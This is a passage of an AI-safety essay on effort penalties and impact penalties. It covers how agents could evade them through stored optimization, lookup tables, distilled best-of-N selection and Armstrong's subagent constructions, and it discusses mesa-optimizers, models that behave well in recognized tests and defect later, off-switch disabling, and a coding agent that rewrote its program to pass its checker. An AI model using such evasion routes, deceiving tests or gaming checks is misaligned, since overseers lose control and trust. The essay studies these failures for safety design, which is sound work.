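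Kinniment notes that an agent which avoids some of the penalty will search harder at its next decision, which makes a further escape more likely. Suppose each partial escape cuts the ticket price to a quarter. The player then chooses from half as large a fraction of the tickets, and her chance of finding the next escape doubles. The first escape takes 1,000 decisions on average, the second 500, the third 250, and so on. After about ten escapes, and about 2,000 decisions in total, she finds one at almost every decision. She behaves as intended for the first half of this time, and the change near the end is very fast. Kinniment warns that a change in the strength of the penalty or in the rewards the agent expects could cause sharp transitions like this, and that they could be hard to anticipate. She suggests that, to keep the risk low, designers would need a very small chance of escape per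 step, a limit on the number of steps, or some other technique for maintaining mildness.

The self-protection argument also assumes that escapes are hard to find. Arbital casts doubt on this by noting that building a strong optimizer may itself be the low-effort option. A sufficiently intelligent person who wants to avoid work might eventually build an AI to do it, since building one takes only limited effort. Within an agent's own thinking, picking the best option from a list can be as easy as picking a random good one. If one in ten of the strategies the player finds acceptable hands the work to another program, she will more likely than not choose one of these within seven decisions.

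The penalty's effect therefore depends largely on which strategies the agent considers first. In Kinniment's model, the agent draws strategies at random, but a trained agent tends to think first of strategies that worked in training. Coding agents have learned to write programs for work they could do step by step, so delegating to a program may be one of their first ideas. The penalty can prevent an agent from searching at length for a way around it, but can't prevent the agent from using one it already knows.

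Kinniment's suggestion that the agent might stay mild while rewriting itself depends on a penalty that measures the search perfectly. If the penalty is flawed and doesn't count a replacement's computation, the agent has a reason to replace itself with one that optimizes harder.

The self-protection effect does not extend to the training process, because the penalty does not make training search less. Suppose the agent has a one in 100,000 chance of trying an escape at each decision. In a training run of 40 million decisions, like those of the Atari agents of Orenstein and colleagues, it would try about 400 times. If the escapes raise its reward soon enough for training to link the two, training will make the agent more likely to repeat them.

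## Whether stored optimization does the same harm as search at decision time

Escaping an effort penalty makes an agent more dangerous only if stored optimization does about as much harm as the search it replaces. Researchers disagree about whether it does, partly because they worry about different failures. When the search took place should matter little if the danger comes from extreme choices, but moving the search into training or precomputation might even be an improvement if the danger comes from a deployed system that can search for itself.

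### A delivery plan with the wrong score

Suppose an agent handles parcels and has 1,000 possible plans for each request. For 999 of them, the score equals the plan's real value, and these values run from 0.001 to 0.999 in steps of 0.001. The last plan marks the parcel as delivered but leaves it in the warehouse. It scores 1.2 and has a real value of −1.

An agent that examines ten random plans and picks the best will come across the fake delivery in one case out of a hundred. Otherwise it gets a plan worth 0.909 on average. Here is how it compares with an agent that examines every plan, and with agents that look up the result of either search:

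| How the agent chooses | Plans examined at decision time | Chance of a fake delivery | Average score | Average real value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searches ten plans | 10 | 1% | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Searches all plans | 1,000 | 100% | 1.2 | −1 |
| Looks up the result of a ten-plan search | 0 | 1% | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Looks up the result of a full search | 0 | 100% | 1.2 | −1 |

The customer's loss depends on how many plans the search compared, regardless of when it compared them, so using a stored table does the same harm as running the search that filled it at decision time. But the effort penalty for a lookup is the same whether a limited or a full search filled the table, so the agent prefers the table from the full search.

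Storage changes the pattern of failures. An agent that searches ten new plans for each decision makes a fake delivery about once in 100 decisions, at unpredictable moments. A table for 100 kinds of request, filled by the same method, has one bad entry on average, and the agent repeats that error whenever the request comes up. The repetition makes the error easier to notice, but customers with that request aren't served until someone notices it.

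### Selection stored in a language model

Developers of language models can either search at decision time or store the result of the search in advance. In best-of-N sampling, a model writes N responses to a prompt, a second model scores them, and the user receives the highest-scoring one. *BOND* (2024) trains a model to match the distribution of these winning responses while writing only one response per prompt.

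Suppose a scoring error gives the top score to a bad response that the original model writes once in 1,000 attempts. Best-of-100 returns it with probability 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5 percent. A model that perfectly matched best-of-100's output distribution would return it just as often while writing one response instead of 100. The same selection nearly eliminates low-scoring responses, since the lowest-scoring one can be returned only if all 100 attempts produce it.

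*An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) points out that a model trained for one round this way only matches best-of-N from the original model. If a second round followed, and both rounds used 100 responses and worked perfectly, the final model would match best-of-10,000 from the original and return the bad response almost every time.

Developers have ordinary reasons to move optimization into training. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) describes a voice system that could not use best-of-N live because it would have had to finish several responses before speaking. Its developers instead trained the model to favor high-scoring responses.

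*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) compares best-of-N, which searches at decision time, with reinforcement learning, which optimizes during training. Both methods optimize an imperfect score, and a second, "gold" score stands in for the real aim. With either method, enough optimization lowers the gold score. Reinforcement learning had to move the model's outputs further from the original model's to produce the same gain or damage. But systems that reached the same imperfect score had about the same gold score, whichever method they used.

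A commenter on Conjecture's post about direct and amortized optimization drew a different lesson. The curve of damage against distance from the original model differs between the two methods, which suggested to the commenter that the two kinds of optimization do behave differently. For displacement, though, the comparison at equal scores matters more, because an agent under an effort penalty is trying to keep its score while computing less. The commenter also noted that the results apply to familiar inputs and that a similar study of unfamiliar ones would be useful.

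Decision-time search need not exploit such errors either. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, find that best-of-N can still exploit them, but propose a variant that provably avoids this in their setting. A model trained to match the variant's choices should also avoid it, to the extent that it copies those choices accurately.

### Staying close to the training data

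In Conjecture's post, Millidge argues that amortized systems are likely to be much safer than direct optimizers. Extra computation makes a direct optimizer search further, and with enough of it the optimizer can find actions that are nothing like its earlier behavior. An amortized system should stay fairly close to the solutions in its training data, even in new situations, and extra computation helps it reproduce the pattern in that data more accurately. If that pattern gives little probability to dangerous actions, more computation should therefore make the system safer.

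Millidge illustrates this by imagining someone asking a language model for a textbook from 2100 that solves AI alignment. The training data contains no such book, only present-day speculation about what it might contain, so a better model would produce more convincing speculation. The same limit should make it hard for an amortized system to invent an entirely new way to exploit its goal. He also expects such systems to improve gradually and predictably as they grow, which would let developers characterize their behavior before deployment.

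But displacement changes what is in the data. A network that learned the full delivery table perfectly would stay very close to its training data by never delivering anything. Millidge's condition that the data should give little probability to dangerous actions fails when a hard search against a flawed goal produced the data. One commenter made a similar point about reinforcement learning, where developers use extra computation mostly to gather more experience. Enough experience will include the unwanted solutions that a direct optimizer would have found, and removing them might be as hard as keeping a direct optimizer away from them. Millidge's argument is stronger for a model trained on ordinary human writing, because most of that text wasn't selected for its score on the agent's goal.

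Other commenters questioned the argument even for ordinary data. One pointed out that any behavior can be described as following a distribution, so fitting that description does not make a system harmless. Another doubted that steady improvement on familiar inputs makes behavior on unfamiliar ones predictable. The chess network of Mészáros and colleagues gives Millidge some support, since it played worse when the rules changed rather than playing well toward a strange new aim. But chess has only one aim, so the experiment could not have revealed much about changed aims.

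### Errors in two different goals

Hubinger and colleagues have another reason to prefer optimization during training. They call a system an optimizer only if it searches internally for options that score well on an objective it represents. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer because its designer did the searching. Likewise, a table filled by exhaustive search isn't an optimizer, even though optimization produced it. They note that a model which learns each output separately, like a table, can never be a mesa-optimizer.

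Hubinger and colleagues worry about mesa-optimizers because training selects a model for its behavior, not its goal. An agent trained to find doors in mazes where every door is red would score equally well if it had learned to find red objects, but in a maze with blue doors it would then skillfully navigate to something else. They expect a time penalty to make mesa-optimizers less likely because it moves work from the model into training. For them this shift is the purpose of the penalty, unlike in research on mild optimization, where the same shift counts as evasion.

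These two programs guard against errors in different goals. Mild optimization addresses errors in the goal that the designers specify, so it aims to reduce the total selection behind each action. Hubinger and colleagues address errors in the goal a model acquires in training, which may be wrong even if the designers' goal is perfect. Moving all the optimization into training could solve the second problem but not the first, because a lookup table has no goal of its own but still reproduces every exploit that its makers' search found.

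The table's entries therefore reflect the designers' goal if the training process fills it, but if a trained agent fills it, they reflect whatever goal the agent acquired. An agent that seeks red objects would store routes to red objects, so its table would contain the error that Hubinger and colleagues wanted to avoid, even though looking up an entry involves no search.

### How a penalty can favor a wrong goal

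Hubinger and colleagues argue that a time penalty makes mesa-optimizers less likely, but that those that do arise may be more likely to have the wrong goal. A mesa-optimizer with the right goal may need a lot of computation to work out which actions serve it. Training can avoid this work by giving the model a simpler goal that usually leads to the same actions, so the stored result is a goal rather than an action or a plan.

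They compare this with human evolution. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but people mostly care about things like food, community and avoiding pain. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly lowers its chance of reproducing twenty years later. Caring about pain directly is much quicker, but it can lead to different choices once the environment changes.

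An example with invented numbers shows when a penalty has this effect. Training can produce any of three cleaning robots. The first tries to get the room clean and works out how each action affects the room. The second tries to collect as much dust as possible in its vacuum cleaner. Hubinger and colleagues, who use this example, point out that such a robot might eventually start vacuuming the soil out of a potted plant. The third follows a table of movements.

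| Robot | Score in training | Steps per decision | Net score, penalty of 0.0001 per step | Net score, penalty of 0.001 | Net score, penalty of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants a clean room | 0.95 | 100 | 0.940 | 0.850 | −0.050 |
| Wants dust in the vacuum cleaner | 0.90 | 20 | 0.898 | 0.880 | 0.700 |
| Follows a table | 0.80 | 1 | 0.800 | 0.799 | 0.790 |

Training favors the robot that searches for the right goal when the penalty is low, and the table when the penalty is high. When the penalty is between about 0.0006 and 0.005 per step, training favors the robot that searches for the wrong goal. A moderate penalty can therefore be worse than none, and a designer who raises the penalty gradually would pass through this range before training favors the table.

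Limited computation can also hide a wrong goal. Hubinger and colleagues describe a model that has a simple, harmless way to achieve its goal and a complicated, harmful one. It behaves well until it has run long enough to find the harmful one. An effort penalty might keep such a model harmless by making it stop early, but if the model can save its work between decisions, it could reach the harmful strategy over several decisions.

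### Whether the smallest circuit can contain an optimizer

In *Open question* (2018), Paul Christiano asked whether selecting only for computational efficiency would rule out a particularly worrying kind of model, one that makes good predictions because they serve some other aim and may stop making them when circumstances change. Such a model has to compute whether to predict well, while a smaller model could skip that step and just predict well. Christiano therefore suspected that the smallest circuit that solves a problem, meaning the one with the fewest logic gates, would not be this kind of model. Hubinger and colleagues speculatively conjectured something broader, that neither the smallest nor the shallowest circuit that solves a problem can be a mesa-optimizer.

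The obvious way to prove the claim is to take a suspect circuit and build a smaller one that solves the same problem. Christiano noted that this may be impractical because the circuit's workings could be as scrambled as an encrypted message.

In the discussion of *Open question*, Wei Dai objected that a very small circuit might pursue subgoals. A circuit that had to match humans at spreading their genes would save computation by seeking food and allies directly, and would keep seeking them where they no longer helped. Christiano agreed that this was important and replied that his argument plausibly covered only models that do their task as a means to something else. He thought models with mistaken subgoals were more likely but easier to deal with, since developers could test them in a wider range of situations. By contrast, a model waiting for a chance to defect would try to behave well in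 any test it recognized.

Another commenter pointed out that some problems require a circuit to simulate an agent. A circuit that predicts an opponent's moves, for example, may have to contain a model of that opponent. Christiano expected that any precise version of the claim would have to exclude such problems.

Evan Hubinger's *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019) argues against the conjecture. For a sufficiently varied set of tasks, the fastest solution may be to run a learning algorithm that finds a policy for each task. But the fastest learning algorithm may find a simple policy that takes longer to run than the fastest one and has its own aims. Hubinger showed that if this happens on even one task in such a set, one can combine the tasks into a single task whose smallest circuit also produces deceptive behavior. The result depends on such a set existing, which he considers plausible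 but does not prove.

A commenter asked why the fastest program would need to learn anything when it could already contain the finished policies. Hubinger replied that a table takes more resources with every task added, and that the size of a circuit includes the size of any table in it. This reply is weaker for a per-decision effort penalty, which counts the lookup but not the storage. Such a penalty favors a table over learning at decision time as long as someone has the resources to build the table, so it might avoid Hubinger's problem because it allows so much optimization to be done before the decision.

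*getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* reviews attempts to solve this problem by making the learning process inside a model prefer fast models too. It finds most of them too inefficient to compete with ordinary training. It also summarizes Paul Colognese's argument that designers should penalize average computation instead of the maximum, because a limit on the maximum leaves a model with spare computation on easy inputs. *distillation of how likely is deceptive alignment*, a summary of a later piece by Hubinger, accepts that deceptive models use more computation than honest ones. But it concludes that favoring models that use less would hurt performance too much to be a practical safeguard.

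### Reasoning models

Millidge's reassurance depends on a system being mostly amortized, and he did not claim that language models would always remain so. He thought a powerful search would be difficult to run within a single pass through a network, because the pass has a fixed length and cannot branch freely. He recognized that a search could extend over many passes if the model reads what it wrote earlier, and he described chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out intermediate steps, as a very basic form of direct optimization. One commenter disputed his claim about single passes, arguing that nobody knows what kind of network a direct optimizer requires. Another expected people to build direct optimizers by running language models in a loop.

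Reasoning models and the agents built on them have since made these exceptions common. *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (2025) analyzes AI agents as search systems that keep trying solutions until a checker accepts one. Such a system eventually finds a correct solution, so the benefit of training is speed. If training lets the model describe a solution in Δ fewer bits, the search finds it 2^Δ times as fast, or about a thousand times as fast for a saving of ten bits.

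In this account, stored optimization makes decision-time search more powerful instead of replacing it. If the checker has a flaw, training that makes an exploit easier to describe speeds up the search for that exploit by the same factor. This is probably how Cui and colleagues' coding agent worked when it studied its checking software and rewrote its program to suit the test. It probably had not memorized that trick, but it had learned enough about software to find it quickly.

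A single pass through a reasoning model may still fit Millidge's picture, but the whole process of reasoning, testing and revising does not fit well. It is less clear how much of the written reasoning is real search, since models can often drop much of it without losing accuracy. An effort penalty on that reasoning would push the system back towards the amortized optimization that Millidge considers safer. Whether the result was safer would again depend on the process that selected the stored responses.

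### Inspection and unforeseen situations

People can examine stored results before the agent acts on them, which is a clear advantage. How much this helps depends on the form of the results. Suppose one entry in 10,000 of a large table is harmful. Checking 300 random entries would find a harmful one only about 3 percent of the time, and a 95 percent chance would require checking about 30,000. If the table also records scores, inspectors can start with the highest. In the delivery example, they would immediately see a plan that scores 1.2 when no ordinary plan scores above 0.999. They would have more trouble finding an exploit that scored about the same as the best ordinary plans.

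A trained network has no list of entries to read, so inspectors mostly have to test its behavior. Hubinger and colleagues show the limits of this with an environment where pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and nothing else can turn it on. An agent whose goal is light and one whose goal is pressing the button behave identically there, so no test of their actions in that environment can distinguish them, though a test with the button disconnected might.

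The differences between stored optimization and search appear in new situations. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) considers the risk of misgeneralization highest in these situations, and *AI Deception* (2025), a survey, warns that a goal learned in training can persist outside the conditions that produced it. In a new situation, stored results may simply fail, but an agent that searches can still pursue its goal competently, which is dangerous if the goal is wrong.

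Suppose operators notice the fake deliveries and remove the agent's access to the delivery records. An agent that follows the table will keep trying an action that no longer works, while an agent that searches may look for another way to make a parcel appear delivered. But if a bridge on the usual route collapses, the searching agent can find another road, while a stored plan with no branch for this event might send the van onto the bridge. A stored plan is easy to stop only if the agent did not anticipate the operators' intervention when it made the plan. If it did, it could have included a response that takes no further search to carry out.

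## How this compares with the subagent problem for impact penalties

An impact penalty penalizes an agent for how much it changes the world, or its own power to change the world, relative to a baseline. Like an effort penalty, it is meant to limit the damage from a badly specified goal, and an agent can evade it in a similar way. The agent builds a subagent, a system that acts in the world but is not subject to the agent's penalty. The agent then does nothing while the subagent takes actions that would have incurred a large penalty if the agent had taken them.

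The subagent problem also applies to limits on computation. In *The subagent problem is really hard* (2015), Stuart Armstrong considers an AI that must achieve some goal within a fixed number of computer cycles. It can use those cycles to create a subagent with the same goal and no limit. His later work on impact penalties goes through the evasion step by step, so we can see how much of it also applies to a lookup table.

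### How impact penalties work

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed attainable utility preservation. The agent receives its ordinary reward minus a charge for changing its ability to achieve a set of other goals, which the designer can generate at random. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the best score the agent could expect on goal i after taking action a in situation s, and let ∅ stand for doing nothing. The charge for an action grows with

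Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|.

A robot that breaks a vase becomes less able to achieve any goal that involves the vase, so it incurs a penalty even if its designers never thought about vases. In small grid worlds, computing the penalty from five random goals was enough to make an agent avoid side effects such as wedging a crate in a corner. The penalty covers gains in ability as well as losses, because an agent that avoids shutdown by hiding from its operators becomes more able to achieve almost any goal. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extends the method to other ways of scoring actions and adjusts the penalty's weight while the agent runs.

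*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) proposes relative reachability, a measure that counts only losses of reachability. It averages how much harder each possible state of the environment has become to reach. A simpler measure that checked only whether the agent could still return to the baseline state would give any irreversible action the maximum penalty, so an agent that had broken one vase could break a hundred more with no further penalty.

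The choice of baseline also matters. If the baseline is the starting state, an agent in a sushi restaurant has a reason to take a dish off the conveyor belt before a customer can eat it, because eating is irreversible. The inaction baseline, which is the state the world would be in if the agent had never acted, removes that reason. But with this baseline, an agent that earns a reward for saving a vase from falling off a conveyor belt will collect the reward and then put the vase back on the belt, because the vase breaks in the baseline.

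Turner and colleagues introduced the stepwise inaction baseline to prevent this. It compares each action with doing nothing at that step only, so the agent incurs the penalty for saving the vase once and gains nothing by undoing the rescue. The penalty is zero whenever the agent does nothing.

An impact penalty that covers only one step ahead can miss delayed effects. Turner and colleagues describe an agent that has two steps to disable its off-switch. At their usual discount rate, staying switched on for good is worth 250 points. But if the agent disables the switch at the first step, the penalty is only 1, because it could have waited and still disabled the switch at the second. Krakovna and colleagues handle delayed effects with inaction rollouts. They compare two predicted futures, one in which the agent takes the action and then does nothing, and one in which it does nothing from the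 start.

### Armstrong's robot and the two buttons

Armstrong's *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020) shows how a subagent defeats these penalties in a small grid world. A robot, A, earns a reward of 1 the first time any robot steps on a blue button, and the reward shrinks by a factor γ for every turn the robots take to get there. The penalty depends on how quickly A itself could reach a red button, which stands for power that the designers don't want it to gain. A starts eight moves from the red button, so its attainable utility for that button is γ⁸, or about 0.92 if γ is 0.99.

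Under the stepwise baseline, A can escape the penalty completely:

1. It assembles a second robot from parts lying beside it, but leaves off the legs. A's quickest way to the red button is still to walk there, so its attainable utility is the same as if it had paused.
2. It programs the second robot to wait for two turns and then do whatever A would like done.
3. It attaches the legs and switches the robot on. A could still walk straight to the red button, because the subagent waits too long to get in the way, so there is again no penalty.
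4. It does nothing from then on, which always incurs a penalty of zero.

In more complicated worlds, a subagent might make A more or less able to reach the red button. A can then program the subagent to help or hinder A just enough to cancel that change if A ever heads for the button. A never does, so the subagent is free to do other things.

Armstrong's *Appendix: how a subagent could get powerful* (2020) shows how an agent, A, could use a subagent to get around an impact penalty. Some squares in its grid permanently give a robot the ability to teleport. The penalty keeps A from moving any closer to these squares, so A zigzags down a corridor to stay two moves away from them. If A can build a subagent, A stays where it is while the subagent goes straight to the nearest of these squares and teleports to the goal.

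Inaction rollouts close part of this loophole. They predict a future in which A does nothing, and A really does nothing after building the subagent, so the subagent can't behave well in the prediction and differently in reality. Armstrong concludes that from the moment A creates the subagent, the stepwise baseline with these rollouts works like the ordinary inaction baseline. A commenter objected that the two baselines are different, and the reply was that they coincide in this case because A never acts again.

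### What survives under the inaction baseline

In Armstrong's grid, nothing changes unless a robot acts, so the inaction baseline is always the starting position. He first considers a penalty that counts only gains in power. To avoid it, A has to stay at least eight squares from the red button, so it must take a winding route of 28 turns to the blue button. A subagent can go straight there in 9 turns without a penalty, so A should build one if building takes fewer than 19 turns. For example, if γ is 0.99 and building takes 5 turns, the reward is worth about 0.87 with the subagent and 0.75 without it.

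The subagent can pass next to the red button because the penalty depends only on what A could do. A is still eight moves away, so its attainable utility remains γ⁸. But if the subagent would obey when A shouted "go south!", A could get the red button pressed in one turn, and its attainable utility would rise to γ. A therefore has to give up some control over the subagent to avoid the penalty.

Designers might want to add the subagent's own ability to reach the red button to the penalty. To do so, they would need to identify the subagent and decide what it could have done. Armstrong points out that a boulder rolling past the button could serve A just as well. Asking what would happen if the boulder decided to turn south makes no sense, and it is unclear why the question makes more sense for a robot whose program does not let it turn.

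The penalty still restricts the subagent somewhat. If the subagent's route crosses the red button, A can get the button pressed by waiting, so A's attainable utility rises and A incurs a penalty. But the subagent only has to avoid pressing the button, while A has to avoid becoming more able to press it. The subagent's restriction can be weak, for example if the button counts as pressed only when a robot stays on it for an odd number of turns. The subagent can then stop there for two turns and move on. A can't do the same without incurring a penalty, because the penalty is calculated as if A would stay for however long it takes to press the button.

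A penalty for losing power works better. In another version of the grid, the red button is 15 moves away and the only legs available are A's own. If A gives them to an independent subagent, A's attainable utility drops from γ¹⁵ to zero and A incurs a penalty. A can avoid the penalty by building a subagent that obeys orders, because A could then send it to the red button. A never has to give that order, but the penalty still achieves its purpose because A keeps the ability the designers wanted to preserve.

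Attainable utility preservation penalizes both gains and losses, so A and its subagent have to satisfy both conditions. Armstrong compares this to keeping little cash in your pocket while carrying a bank card. He summarizes the results under the inaction baseline for three measures, including "twenty billion questions", an earlier proposal of his that penalizes changes to a very large number of facts about the world:

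| Measure | What it penalizes | Can the agent build a subagent? | Does this neutralize the penalty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty billion questions | Changes to the world | Yes | No |
| Relative reachability | Losing the ability to reach states | Yes | No |
| Attainable utility preservation | Changes in the agent's ability to achieve goals | Probably | Mostly |

Armstrong finds that under the stepwise baseline, subagents can neutralize all of these kinds of penalty. His evidence is constructed examples and mathematics, not experiments with trained agents. With many auxiliary goals, the subagent's program would have to satisfy many conditions at once. He expects a capable agent to manage this, partly because almost any useful action incurs some penalty, so the subagent only has to make the penalty smaller than it would otherwise be.

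### What the two failures have in common

Both penalties apply to one system at one moment. The stepwise impact penalty compares what the agent could achieve after an action with what it could achieve after a pause. A per-decision effort penalty adds up the computation the agent does while choosing an action. Neither formula has a term for what a system built by the agent does later, or for what the agent stored earlier. The agent can therefore reduce either penalty by having the important work done elsewhere or at another time.

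Armstrong notes that an agent can evade an impact penalty without a subagent by restricting its own future actions. If A makes itself unable to turn while walking, it can walk straight past the red button to the blue one, because it can no longer turn off towards the red button.

This resembles following a stored plan, but the plan has to meet different conditions. To evade an impact penalty, A must be unable to depart from the plan, because the penalty depends on what A could do. A can remain free to depart from it when evading an effort penalty, and only needs a plan good enough that it doesn't have to plan again.

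### Where they differ

Suppose a delivery agent could make three things: a table of good routes, a fleet of robot vans that obey it, or the same vans with a program that ignores its orders. The two penalties would treat these differently:

| What the agent makes | Effort penalty afterwards | Attainable-utility penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Table of routes | One lookup per delivery | None |
| Vans that obey it | One command per delivery | Counts whatever it could order the vans to do |
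| Vans that ignore it | None | Little or none, if it programs them as Armstrong describes |

The table incurs no attainable-utility penalty because the formula already assumes that the agent would choose the best action for each goal, however much computation that took. Such an agent gains no ability from knowing good routes in advance. An impact penalty therefore does not discourage an agent from storing optimization, though it may still penalize what the agent does with the results.

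A table also does not need autonomy, so an agent that makes one keeps full control and can ignore or delete its entries. Armstrong's agent can benefit from a subagent only by giving up some control, and it risks the subagent turning out to have a different goal.

The agent that reads the table is also still subject to the effort penalty, which is small only because a lookup takes little computation. In situations the table doesn't cover, the agent still has to search and incur the full penalty. Armstrong's agent, by contrast, never acts again, and its subagent can search without limit in any new situation. Of the three forms of stored optimization, a successor policy that acts by itself is most like a subagent, especially if it can also search.

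An impact penalty depends on the world, while an effort penalty depends on the process of choosing. Under the inaction baseline, the subagent can't press the red button without raising A's penalty, because doing so changes what A can attain. The stepwise baseline without rollouts loses this protection, since A's penalty stays at zero once A does nothing. An effort penalty never provides this protection, because a lookup takes the same effort whether it leads to an ordinary delivery or a fake one. But an impact penalty doesn't limit thinking, so an agent could spend a year working out how to program a subagent that evades it. With both penalties, the agent would also be penalized for that work, unless it did the work between decisions.

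The penalties also fail at different stages. The stepwise impact penalty fails while A is building the subagent, because each step leaves A's attainable utility unchanged. Armstrong's construction would no longer work if designers could make the penalty count the subagent's future effects at that point. An effort penalty can count all the effort of building a table and still fail later. In the earlier break-even example, counting all of that effort only delayed the table's benefit until the 102nd decision.

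Displacement also takes less ingenuity. Training can put stored answers into a network's weights without any agent planning it. An agent that evades an impact penalty in Armstrong's way has to write the subagent's program before attaching its legs, and make the program respond correctly to an attempt on the red button that will never happen. Training might select for such behavior, but it would have to find a sequence of actions that works. So displacement is the more likely failure in systems that can't yet plan far ahead.

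### What counts as a subagent

Designers might try to repair either penalty by including whatever the agent's subagents do, but they would then need to define a subagent. *The subagent problem is really hard* lists cases that make this difficult. The agent might work through a corporation, an employee, a thousand pieces of code on different computers, or an idea that spreads among people. A pile of rocks with water running through it could be a work of art or a slow computer.

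Armstrong (2016), in *Tackling the subagent problem*, warns that an imperfect definition of a subagent gives an agent a reason to build something just outside it. He tries to define a subagent by how it processes information. In his example, an AI wants a paperclip that lies behind one of a hundred doors, and opening one door seals the others. The AI is about to go to sleep, and someone will announce the right door a few seconds later. A robot programmed to open a random door succeeds 1 percent of the time, while one that can listen to the announcement and act on it always succeeds. The difference in results could measure how much of an agent the robot is. Armstrong expects the idea to fail unless something is added to it.

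Stored optimization is one reason it might. Suppose the AI learns before it goes to sleep that the paperclip is behind door 37, and programs the robot to open that door. This robot also succeeds every time, but it processes no information about where the paperclip is. It is as much of an agent as the robot that listens if we judge by results, but no more of an agent than the one that opens a random door if we judge by its own processing. Neither standard shows that the AI chose the door beforehand.

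Designers would also have to decide how much of what happens later to attribute to the agent. A commenter on Armstrong's illustrated post compared this to deciding who is responsible when Alice and Bob's son Carl walks around and breaks a vase, which depends on many things, including Carl's age. The commenter considered penalizing any increase in how well the auxiliary goals can be achieved, without subtracting what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. But the agent would then have a reason to stop people from becoming good at those goals, because the formula does not distinguish people from subagents. Another commenter replied that an agent that could observe everything would instead stop people from actually optimizing for those goals, but thought the change a decent idea if the agent could not observe everything.

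An effort penalty that covered delegated work would raise the same difficulty about human thinking. Suppose an agent offers a prize for the best delivery plan, a thousand people enter, and it uses the winning plan. If the penalty leaves out human thinking, the agent gets a search through a thousand plans but is penalized only for writing the announcement. If the penalty includes human thinking, the agent is also penalized whenever its owner spends an hour checking its work, which gives it a reason to present plans in a way that discourages people from checking them. Proposals to penalize delegated optimization need a rule that distinguishes the contest from the checking.

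Turner rejected the idea that impact penalties need such a rule. In the discussion of Armstrong's illustrated post, he called responsibility "a red herring in impact measurement" and argued that simple measures had already worked in complex environments. But in a comment on Armstrong's *Appendix*, he wrote that the agent can make the formal measure of its power stop matching its actual power, and he called solving this subagent problem the main open challenge for impact measurement. He thought the cause might be a design flaw in the measure, which would be an easier problem than specifying human values.

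Turner then proposed a penalty based on the agent's ability to earn its own reward. A subagent that kept this ability from rising would also prevent the agent from getting more of what it wants. Armstrong replied with a counterexample in which the agent programs the subagent to act differently depending on when it is finished. If the agent finishes it on schedule, the subagent holds the agent back for one turn before starting work. If the agent finishes it one turn late, the subagent starts at once. The subagent starts work at the same time in either case, so the agent loses nothing by pausing during construction. Since the penalty compares each action with a pause, it stays at zero. Armstrong traced the weakness to the agent's ability to restrict its own future actions. Turner basically agreed but did not think this ruled out the approach, because better designs had already overcome earlier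 objections.

Even if Turner is right about impact penalties, his answer does not carry over easily to effort penalties. If designers can measure an agent's power accurately, they can limit it without deciding who is responsible for each later event. To measure the effort behind an action, however, they have to decide whether computation by the prize contestants, the owner and the training process counts as the agent's effort.

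## Repairs: charging for training, storage and history, or limiting the outcome instead

One repair is a whole-history measure, which counts the computation that went into an agent's tables, weights and plans, whoever performed it, as well as the computation the agent spends on each decision. Narrower repairs either penalize something easier to observe, such as stored data or energy, or remove the agent's means of storing work. Quantilizers limit the agent's choice of actions directly, so they don't require a measure of effort.

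### Counting all computation

In its simplest form, a whole-history measure has the agent maximize

E[U] − λ · E[T + k₁ + k₂ + … + kₙ]

where T is all the computation outside the agent's decisions, including its training. An agent that fills a table or works out a plan overnight now incurs the full penalty for that work, and a successor policy adds its whole training run to T.

Reuse still dilutes the penalty, because the training computation T is counted only once while the stored result helps with every later decision. Suppose a language model trains on 2 trillion tokens. Training takes about three times as much computation per token as use, so once the model has processed 6 trillion tokens for its users, training accounts for half of the total computation. After 600 trillion tokens, it accounts for about 1 percent.

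A designer could prevent the dilution by adding T again at every decision. The player at Kinniment's slot machine would then stop at the same ticket no matter how many decisions it served. But if the language model writes 1,000 tokens per decision, T is six billion times as large as the computation needed to write them. Anyone who used this score to choose how long to train would barely train the model.

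The penalty on T also affects only decisions about how much computation to use. Once training has finished, T is the same for every action the model could take, so subtracting it doesn't change which action scores best. The penalty doesn't affect gradient descent either, because the number of training steps doesn't depend on the weights. It can influence developers, or a program that compares training runs of different lengths. It can also influence an agent that is deciding whether to build its own table, so it addresses the agent route more directly than the training route.

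The designer must also decide how far back to count effort. The chess network of Ruoss and colleagues learned from an engine's evaluations, and a designer might count the work of producing those along with the network's own training. But people had also spent years developing the engine, and players had studied chess for centuries before that. Any starting point leaves earlier work unpenalized, which gives the agent a reason to use existing results. If counting began today, an agent could download the seven-piece chess tables without any penalty for the months of computation that produced them.

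*Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents* warns that a penalty on all computation also favors strategies that are simple to carry out, so a designer could not adjust the agent's mildness without changing which strategies it prefers. Kinniment suggests reducing this problem by building systems in which all strategies take either little computation or about the same amount to carry out.

She also describes a possible benefit, using the example of an agent that has a fixed time to solve increasingly difficult puzzles and can go back to check its answers. Once the agent is confident enough, the penalty for further computation exceeds the gain, so it may do best to turn itself off. But if the puzzles are too hard or the penalty is too high, it may do best to give up immediately.

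### The European Commission's rule for training

The European Union's AI Act adds up the computation used to train a general-purpose model and presumes that the model poses systemic risks if the total exceeds 10²⁵ operations. The provider must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattacks. The Act sets a threshold rather than a penalty on each operation, but both require deciding which operations to count.

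The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) contain a detailed answer. They do not bind providers, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them and has had the power to impose fines since 2 August 2026. An amendment to the AI Act took effect in July 2026, but the provisions on general-purpose models continue to apply as planned, according to Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force*. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) gives 2026 dates for the guidelines, but the text itself is dated 18 July 2025.

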